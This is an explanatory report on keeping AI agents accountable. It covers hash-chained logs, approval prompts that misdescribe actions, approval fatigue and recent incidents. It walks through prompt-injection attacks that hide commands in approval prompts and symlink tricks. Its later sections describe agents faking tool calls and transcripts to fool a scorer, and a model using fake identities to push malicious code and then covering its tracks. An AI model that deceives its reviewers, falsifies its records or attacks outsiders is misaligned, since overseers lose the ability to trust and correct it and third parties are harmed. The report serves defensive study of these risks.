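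This has also come up outside the laboratory. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had researched ways to alter or delete their transcripts because they mistakenly believed an automated scorer would check them. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) describes agents that tried to erase traces of their activity, though the security firm that studied them could not determine whether they did so deliberately. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), Rein observes that agents in recent incidents left a good deal of evidence behind, but still recommends treating the systems that record and display transcripts as security-critical.

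An append-only log allows new entries but not changes to old ones. The operating system or the storage service enforces this rule, so an attacker who controls an account that can turn the rule off can then alter old entries.

A hash-chained log permits changes but makes them detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text that matches. Each entry's fingerprint covers its number, its text and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a log of three entries, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

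| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the customer list | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent deletes the customer list | 7c1e | 4b90 |
| 3 | Agent reports that it has finished | 4b90 | e2d5 |

Suppose someone changes "deletes" to "copies" in entry 2. A checking program recalculates the fingerprint, gets something other than 4b90 and reports a break. If the forger also replaces 4b90 with the new value, the break moves to entry 3, which still contains 4b90. The forger can then update entry 3 and recalculate its fingerprint, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The last fingerprint is no longer e2d5, but only someone who kept a copy of e2d5 elsewhere can detect the change.

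Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid but shorter chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, therefore has the checker compare the log with a final fingerprint and an entry count stored separately. The system can also mix a secret key into the fingerprints, so that someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key cannot rebuild the chain.

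*NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chaining to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents, which Schneier and Kelsey later adapted to logs on computers that an attacker might take over. Recent papers add measurements for agents. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions. A plain hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry could expose the change. It revealed every reordering but could not detect a fork, in which the log's owner shows different versions to different people.

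Adding a fingerprint for each batch of 100 entries revealed changes to the last entry, and publishing those fingerprints on a public blockchain revealed forks. These results follow from how the chain works, so the use of simulated data matters less for them than for the speed figures. Recording an action took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain JSON log, and the overhead was similarly small in a check on 38 actions from a real coding agent. The researchers estimate that publishing the fingerprints would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap blockchain. They think a company that needs the log only for its own audits can skip the blockchain and use a hash chain with storage that cannot be overwritten.

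Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, avoids most of the conflict by computing the log's chain from hashes of the sensitive material instead of the material itself. The operator can then erase the material and still verify the chain.

### Entries that were false from the start

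A hash chain that matches an independently kept fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the log since that fingerprint was recorded, but not that the entries are true. If a forger uses a line break in a username to add a false line, the logging program gives that line a valid hash like any other. Developers therefore need to escape input such as usernames before they chain the entries.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by Aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false entries. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs.

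A log can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record lacked tool calls for this or one other reason, and nothing in the files showed that they were missing. Across all the harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

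### Who writes the log

A log that an agent writes about itself, such as a list of the steps it took, is only as reliable as the agent. A log kept by the harness is more reliable if the agent cannot edit the file, because the agent then does not choose what is recorded, but the harness must still record events accurately. Reviewers can check both logs against a third kept by a separate system that neither the agent nor the harness can access.

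*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for that email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false, and an auditor with only the agent's log would probably have accepted it. Even with all three logs, an auditor could not tell what the employee meant to approve.

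Dai and colleagues built such a separate log, which they call a ledger. One part recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another recorded the programs that ran and the files that changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's record to find events missing from the record and entries that appeared only in the record, which might have been invented.

People and language models also tried to judge, without the ledger, whether someone had altered a record. The alterations were subtle enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not reliably tell which was altered.

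| Check | Altered records detected | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The ledger figures come from a different set of runs, with every rule fixed in advance. The zero applies only to the search for invented text. The search for missing text flagged 15 of the 84 records, all because SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls. In an earlier test on unfamiliar records, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers extended their list of harmless differences. A ledger for a new harness will probably need some similar tuning.

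The models that read the logs identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. They could use a log well without being able to tell whether it was genuine, so giving a suspicious log to a more capable model is a poor substitute for having a second log.

A ledger has gaps too. If a harness gives the model a false test result and records the same false result, the traffic between them matches the record. This happened in 11 runs, and the ledger's program monitor caught it every time because it had recorded that the tests failed. The monitor recorded only whether a program succeeded, not what it printed. An operator could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. No run lasted more than seven minutes, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

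### Use in agent software so far

Deployed agents mostly lack these protections. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote the log. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model from another company also found no framework that qualified. Nobody checked this finding by hand, but it agrees with *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier survey that found only two approaches whose records had cryptographic protection or another way to reveal tampering.

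Standards and law may slowly change how agent logs are kept. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes a hash-chained JSON format for them. The draft gives August 2026 as the start date for the EU AI Act's logging rules, but Zhao gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not require cryptographic protection. It also does not specify which records would settle a dispute about what an agent did.

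## Approval prompts that misdescribe the action

An approval prompt lets a person stop an agent's action before it happens, whereas a log shows the action only afterward. This safeguard works only if the prompt describes the action correctly.

### How an approval prompt is built

The model proposes a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to edit. The harness compares the call with rules, some written by the user and some saved from earlier approvals. If the rules neither allow nor forbid the call, the harness displays a prompt and waits for an answer. Wang (2026) argues in *Approval Laundering* that coding agents have no further safeguard once the person agrees.

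Approval prompts differ in how much they show about the action. Most products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus in its default setting give hardly any context beyond a question like "Allow this action?" Claude Code can add a one-line description of what a command does.

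The agent writes the description in the approval prompt, so the person reviewing an action reads the agent's own account of it. An agent compromised by prompt injection can write a false description. Descriptions can also be incomplete without an attack. Wang gave Claude Code an ordinary task 20 times and used a program to check whether the description named the file that the command touched. In two runs, it didn't. The program only compared words, so the test doesn't show that a reader would have been misled.

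Removing the description would not solve the problem, because commands can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script that can contain anything.

### Lies-in-the-Loop

*Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, published by the security company Checkmarx in September 2025, describes an attack on the approval prompt. The researchers planted instructions in a GitHub issue, which almost anyone can write on a public project. When a developer asked Claude Code to deal with the issue, the agent requested permission for a command followed by very long, harmless-looking text, which pushed the dangerous part off the top of the terminal window. The visible part looked like a security report with a proposed fix.

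The hidden command only opened the computer's calculator, but an attacker could have chosen a different one. Checkmarx reports that every developer who took part approved the prompt. It doesn't say how many there were or how it chose them, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often. Checkmarx adds that the attack doesn't succeed on every run because a model's behaviour varies.

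Anthropic had already rejected a simpler report from the same researchers because Claude Code asked for confirmation before running the command. The company rejected this one for the same reason. "Users are responsible for carefully reviewing all permission prompts", its staff wrote, and they said this included scrolling up to see the whole prompt.

A second post, Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, appeared in December 2025. It points out that an attacker can put harmless text both before and after the dangerous part, so a user who scrolls to the top may still miss it. An attacker can also influence Claude Code's one-line description through prompt injection.

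The researchers found a related weakness in Copilot Chat for VS Code, which did not properly sanitise markdown in its approval dialog. The dialog displayed the command correctly while the user was deciding and rendered the markdown only afterwards, so the flaw could not mislead anyone into approving. An agent that rendered the markdown before the user decided could display a false prompt.

Microsoft received that report on 15 October 2025 and closed it on 4 November without a fix. It replied that the behaviour required several unusual steps by the user, did not reproduce reliably, and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. It still called the report a thoughtful observation and passed it to its engineers, who would look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

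Checkmarx recommends that developers limit the length of prompts, keep a command visibly separate from its arguments, and write the description only after the rest of the prompt is complete. It considers none of these sufficient alone. The length limit is probably the easiest to justify, since a legitimate request rarely needs several screens of text.

### GhostApproval

A symbolic link looks like a file but points to another file, which may be elsewhere on the computer. A program that writes to the link changes the other file. Attackers have used such links since the early days of Unix. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reports that six coding assistants mishandled them.

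In the tests, a project contained a link that looked like an ordinary settings file, and the project's instructions included an instruction to edit it. When the user told the assistant to set up the project, the assistant changed a file outside the project instead. Depending on the file, an attacker could then log in to the developer's computer and run code there.

Three of the six assistants asked for approval first, but their prompts named the link instead of the file it led to. The other three wrote to the file before the user could object.

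| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Anthropic rejected the report, though newer versions warn the user |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed on 22 May |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the edit | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
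| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the edit | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Augment | No request for approval | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |

The Claude Code test is the most relevant to supervision. The model's reasoning included the fact that the apparent settings file was really a link to something else. The user needed to know this, but the prompt showed only a request to edit "project_settings.json".

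Anthropic and Wiz disagree about when Claude Code began to warn users. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards follow the link and warn before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July 2026 that it had added the warning on its own initiative in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report on 14 February. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Neither company has explained the difference, though the warning may have missed the case Wiz tested.

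Google owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, and competes with the other five vendors. This warrants some caution about Wiz's severity ratings, though Wiz also rated Google's product critical.

Wiz advises developers to find the file's real destination before displaying the prompt, to warn the user clearly if it is outside the project, and never to write before the user agrees. These changes are modest, since the harness has to find the destination anyway to write the file.

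### Whether these flaws are the vendor's responsibility

Anthropic told Wiz that the attack fell outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of attacks the product should withstand, because the user had consented twice, by confirming that they trusted the folder and then approving the edit. Microsoft similarly assumes that users trust the code they run.

This position is defensible because a developer who opens a stranger's project and runs its code has already given the stranger many ways to cause harm, and no prompt can cover them all. A vendor also needs a clear line between a flaw in its product and a mistake by its user. Anthropic drew one by asking researchers for attacks that run without the user's consent. Checkmarx disagreed but could "see their point of view" and called Anthropic's policy consistent.

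Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names one file and the agent writes to another, the user has formally approved the real action without deciding whether it should happen. Wiz does not claim to have settled who should detect a malicious project, but notes that Amazon, Cursor and Google all treated the problem as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's developers did the same when a tool's title could change the text of their approval prompt.

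Anthropic's argument works better against Lies-in-the-Loop than against GhostApproval. A patient user could have found the command by scrolling up in Checkmarx's prompt, but GhostApproval's prompt omitted the destination, so reading it carefully would not have helped. Trusting a folder is also weak evidence that the user trusts edits outside it. The folder argument doesn't fully cover Lies-in-the-Loop either, because the hostile text came from a GitHub issue, not the folder.

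A vendor may reject a report and still improve its product without publishing an advisory, which leaves users with no easy way to find out which versions to avoid.

### What Consent Integrity requires

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a standard for approval prompts called Consent Integrity. It adapts a rule for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires the document on the screen to match the one the signature covers. Hardware wallets, small devices for approving cryptocurrency payments, apply the rule by sending the payment details from a secure chip directly to a trusted display, so malicious software on the user's computer cannot alter what the user sees.

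The rule is harder to apply to agents. The component that usually describes the action is the one that may be hostile, so a separate program, which Weng calls a mediator, has to write the description. An agent's action can also be harder to describe than a payment. A payment consists of an amount and a recipient, which a person can understand, but an agent's action may reach the mediator as an encoded command or a request to start an unfamiliar program.

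Consent Integrity has four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering:** the mediator creates the description from the action itself and not from anything the agent says about it.
2. **Faithfulness:** the description includes every fact that matters for security, such as contact with an outside server, access to passwords, permanent deletion, or a change outside the project.
3. **Trusted path:** the prompt and the user's answer travel through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
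4. **Binding to execution:** no action other than the one on display can run under the user's approval.

The first condition addresses Lies-in-the-Loop, because extra text from the agent no longer shapes the description. The second would address the three misleading prompts in GhostApproval by requiring prompts to show the real destination of a write.

No program can fully meet the second condition, since none can work out what every command will do. Weng therefore requires only that the mediator mark any action it cannot analyse as "uninspectable" and ask the user, and that it never present such an action as safe. Weng calls a failure to do this a silent approval bypass.

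Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, analyses commands, writes the descriptions and binds each approval to one action. Weng assumes that the trusted path exists and that the agent must send every action through the mediator, but the prototype provides neither safeguard. These are large assumptions, because without the safeguards an agent could bypass the mediator and ignore its prompts, or draw over a prompt and falsify it. Weng tested the prototype against a simple program that imitated a dishonest agent, not against commercial agents.

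### Missed abuses and needless warnings

The prototype flagged or explained all 22 malicious examples that Weng wrote for it. Weng gives this result little weight because the same person wrote the analyser and the test. Two public collections of commands provide a better check.

GTFOBins catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The prototype let 10.0% of them pass silently and flagged the rest. In 792 cases, about two thirds of its warnings, it could only mark the command as uninspectable, so the user learned that something might be wrong but not what. It identified a specific danger in the other 405.

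The 133 silent passes vary in seriousness. Most wrote to temporary folders, which the prototype did not count as outside the project. Others created files that would cause harm only if a later command used them, or did something harmless in itself, such as making a folder. Weng describes 21 as a genuine gap, in which a trusted program offered a way to do something that the analyser did not recognise.

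The other collection, tldr-pages, contains examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of the 28,798 commands in tldr-pages as uninspectable and let 4.1% run without a prompt.

Both results depend on the prototype's trust list, the set of programs whose commands may pass without a prompt if the analyser finds no danger in them. All the silent passes involved programs on the list. In the other collection, 83.4% of the commands were uninspectable simply because their program was not on it. A shorter list would catch more abuse but cause even more prompts about ordinary commands. Better analysis can improve this trade-off somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise more kinds of writing and password access, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%.

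The 87% figure probably overstates how often a working developer would see such a prompt. The tldr collection covers 6,503 tools, including many obscure ones, but most people use a few commands repeatedly. A trust list adapted to one person's work could do much better. The 10% figure has the opposite limitation, because an attacker who knows the list can choose a command that passes.

### Binding an approval to the exact action

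An accurate prompt is little use if the agent can get approval for one action and then run another. Weng's mediator prevents this by storing a hash of the approved action and refusing to run any action whose hash doesn't match. It refused all three substitutions Weng tried, which the design guarantees as long as every action passes through the mediator.

Wang extends the idea to which agent is acting and when. In 18 of 19 runs of Claude Code, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) acted under an approval the user had given to the main agent. Wang's "Approval Token" ties each approval to a particular agent, session and tool, and to either a set of arguments or a permission rule, with a time limit. When applied to the recorded runs, it stopped every case in which a subagent used the main agent's approval.

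The token helped much less with commands that set off other programs. In 9 of 20 runs, an approved command to save the user's work also saved a change that the user had not meant to include, because of an automatic step in the project. The token would have stopped only one of these. In the other eight, the agent ran exactly the command that the user had approved, so the token had no mismatch to detect. Wang set up these situations deliberately, so the rates don't measure how often they arise in ordinary projects.

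*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap across 111 approvals and the actions that followed. In 40 cases, the approval record correctly named the command but omitted at least one type of effect, such as writing files or using the network. General knowledge about what each command does reduced this to 17 cases, and reading the project's configuration as well reduced it to 13.

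Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict a command's effects before it ran and attach the predictions to the approval. On 17 new workflows, this cut the number of omitted effects from 10 to 3. But a cautious prediction can include effects that never happen. For one package installation, a prediction based on general knowledge of the command wrongly included network access. Many such warnings in a prompt would give the user another reason to stop reading.

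### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop paying close attention to them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and others call approval fatigue. In the largest measurement, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

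Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Most testers missed the command before they had seen many prompts, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the explanation. They also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and might have been more careful on their own computers. Anthropic published the figures to support a change in its product, which now has an automatic classifier review most actions by default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmless commands it blocked. Weng cites an independent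 test in which an earlier version of the classifier missed a substantial share of risky actions.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did the same, so their care in reviewing code did not carry over to approving actions.

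Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review. The answers are self-reported, and some respondents may not have wanted to admit to careless approval.

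*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. The study looked only at cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how risky automatic approval is overall.

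*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit or the need to keep working, and should not count as evidence of growing trust. It recommends that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action, which would help people save their attention for actions they can't undo.

The 87% in Weng's results is therefore more than an inconvenience. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second may be less safe, because routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. The paper models this effect without testing it on people, but the decline in Anthropic's experiment fits the model. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic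 reviewers that offered little explanation or control.

### Accurate prompts and understanding

Consent Integrity guarantees that the prompt matches the action, but not that the person understands it. Weng leaves whether people understand the prompts to future studies.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) provides the best evidence so far. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks for approval to send it. The prompt can correctly name the file and the auditor, and both look acceptable. The user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

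The researchers recruited 80 volunteers, divided them among four designs of prompt, and had each person judge six unsafe and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
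| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The second row is closest to what an accurate prompt provides, and people still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. More context helped, but even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of them. With 20 people per design, its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see, so people at work may well be less alert.

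A reviewer who reads a clear statement of an action's consequence may believe it and not check further, even if the program that wrote it made a mistake. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it, but they have not yet tested whether people notice a false statement.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond when a compromised agent deceives them during realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or managing email. Only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed the attack, and experts did worse in some scenarios. Some warnings made people trust the agent more, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the person's work and be easy to check.

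Better prompts also take longer to read. The design with the fewest unsafe approvals took about 17 seconds more per decision than the short description, or about 28 minutes more over 100 prompts. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should decide the clear cases and send people only the uncertain ones, stating what evidence is missing. That would save time only if uncertain cases were rare, but an analyser like Weng's would classify most commands outside its trust list as uncertain.

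## What changes if the agent itself is the adversary

In nearly all the attacks described so far, the hostile text came from an outsider or from a researcher testing a product. The same flaws could also serve an agent that worked against its supervisors without anyone steering it. The argument for preparing for this has four premises:

1. Reviewers judge an agent by what their displays show.
2. Displays act on some of the text they show.
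3. The agent chooses much of that text.
4. An agent might come to work against its reviewers.

If all four are true, developers have to secure the display against the agent itself, whatever they do about outsiders.

### Reliance on displays and control of the text

The raw record is usually too long for reviewers to read. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is an extreme example. Three investigators spent six days on about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They had AI agents search the transcripts and pick out short passages for people to check, and those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. A reviewer in this position sees only the material that one program selected, as displayed by another program.

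Whether a display executes commands embedded in the text depends on the tool and its version. The published cases show that many tools did, though vendors have since fixed most of them. This is also the easiest premise for developers to make false, because they can decide which commands a renderer executes, while nobody can yet guarantee what an agent's aims will be. If the renderer executes none and shows every character, the argument no longer applies to that tool.

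A transcript contains messages, commands and file names that the agent writes, but also tool output, which a reviewer would expect to be outside the agent's control. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript showed an agent running a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and the command finished at once. The most advanced version of this required the agents to break out of their closed environment, so an agent in a well-secured harness may not have the same control.

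### No known case of an unprompted attack on a display

No published case described here shows a model attacking a reviewer's display without a person steering it. Researchers wrote the hostile instructions in the demonstrations against chat windows, terminals and approval prompts. The demonstrations show that a model can produce hostile output and that a tool will act on it, but not that a model would do this for its own reasons. Models also produce broken markdown by mistake, which can mislead a reader just as badly but isn't evidence of intent.

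The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because the largest searches of agent transcripts were designed to find something else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and no others as severe. A search that starts by filtering for signs of internet access is poorly suited to finding text that misleads a reviewer.

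The nearest evidence about what agents do without an outsider's instructions comes from two incidents in July 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and the scorer

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents exchanged information on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

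Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. According to METR, they could have submitted the flags for full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they set out to make their transcripts look honest.

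At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. All the fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism produced. METR saw no agent alter an earlier transcript entry by 13 July, the end of the period it investigated.

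The agents' written reasoning points fairly consistently to one motive. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed manipulating transcripts always wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The attack on Hugging Face had much the same purpose. Of 100 agents that joined it in the busiest period, 97 gave access to the scorer or information about it as one of their reasons.

Signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people were rare and weak. METR's typical example of the most serious signs is an agent that submitted malicious code under a misleading description. The agent was targeting Hugging Face, not its supervisors at OpenAI.

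The agents often acknowledged that they were breaking the rules. One overrode its own objection to the attack, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, and METR had limited means of checking it. METR could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. It relied for its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, and found that Sol's accounts often reflected the viewpoint of the agent being described. Sol's first account of the misleading code submission didn't make clear that it was malicious. Sol's analysis may have excused or missed other deception too.

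The agents discussed the cheating openly in their reasoning and showed no interest in altering that reasoning, though anyone with the full transcript could read it. This counts against a hidden plan to deceive people.

The incident therefore shows agents falsifying the record of their own actions to pass a check, with no human attacker directing them. It doesn't show that they were trying to deceive their supervisors. Even without that intent, a false tool result in a transcript misleads a human reviewer as well as a scorer.

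### Claude Mythos 5 and the code reviewer

In the other incident, an agent did try to deceive a human reviewer, though not one of its own supervisors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a security exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

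In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

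Here the agent needed a person's approval to reach its goal, and it tried to get that approval by deceit, although nobody had told it to. This is the best evidence so far that an agent might work against a reviewer. The agent used false names and false statements, as any dishonest GitHub user could, and did not exploit a flaw in how the page displayed text, so this was not a display attack.

AISI also found that the agent had tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them. This is closer to a display attack in one respect, because the agent wrote text meant to act on the software reading it. But the targets were other people's AI tools, not tools for supervising the agent.

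The conditions of the test encouraged this behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent did the same in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

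AISI explains the agent's behavior as an attempt to complete its task. None of the agents attacked AISI's own systems or tried to break out of the test environment. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. This matters because an agent that believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise would not have been trying to deceive a real person.

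In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

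These results weaken the innocent explanation but don't prove that the model meant to harm anyone. A model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what guided it during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have behaved this way. In tests before its release, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). All the actions in those tests were simulated.

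Newer Claude models have behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If the models improved only because they recognised the test, the results are weak evidence of how they would treat a reviewer outside a test.

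### How much adversarial intent the argument needs

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. By that standard, both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents were misaligned. But neither incident shows an agent that has a lasting aim of its own and treats its supervisors as opponents.

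The argument about displays does not require such an agent. An agent that will deceive whoever can keep it from finishing a task poses some risk to anyone who can reject its work. In these incidents, the agents' own supervisors were not in that position. OpenAI's agents expected an automated scorer, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs live. That the agents largely left their supervisors alone is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if a supervisor could stop them.

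Developers have good reason to secure their displays even if no agent ever works against its supervisors, because prompt-injected agents have already leaked data and misled users in tests of real products. An agent that deceives for its own reasons mainly changes which protections matter most.

### The two adversaries compared

The published incidents don't compare the two kinds of agent directly, so the following comparison is an inference from how the attacks work.

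| Question | Injected agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does filtering what the agent reads help? | Yes, if the filter recognises the planted text | Very little, because nobody has planted anything |
| Does the attack need an outside recipient? | Yes, if the aim is to steal data | No, if the aim is to get past a reviewer |
| What matters most in the display? | Displaying text has no side effects | The display shows everything in the raw record |

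Filtering out everything on the message board would have slowed the spread of fake tool calls among OpenAI's agents, because many of them learned the technique from code that other agents had posted there. But at least three agents seem to have faked a tool call before the method that later spread had appeared, so filtering would not have stopped the problem entirely. METR also notes that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. An agent that does this partly resembles a prompt-injected agent, even if no human outsider is involved.

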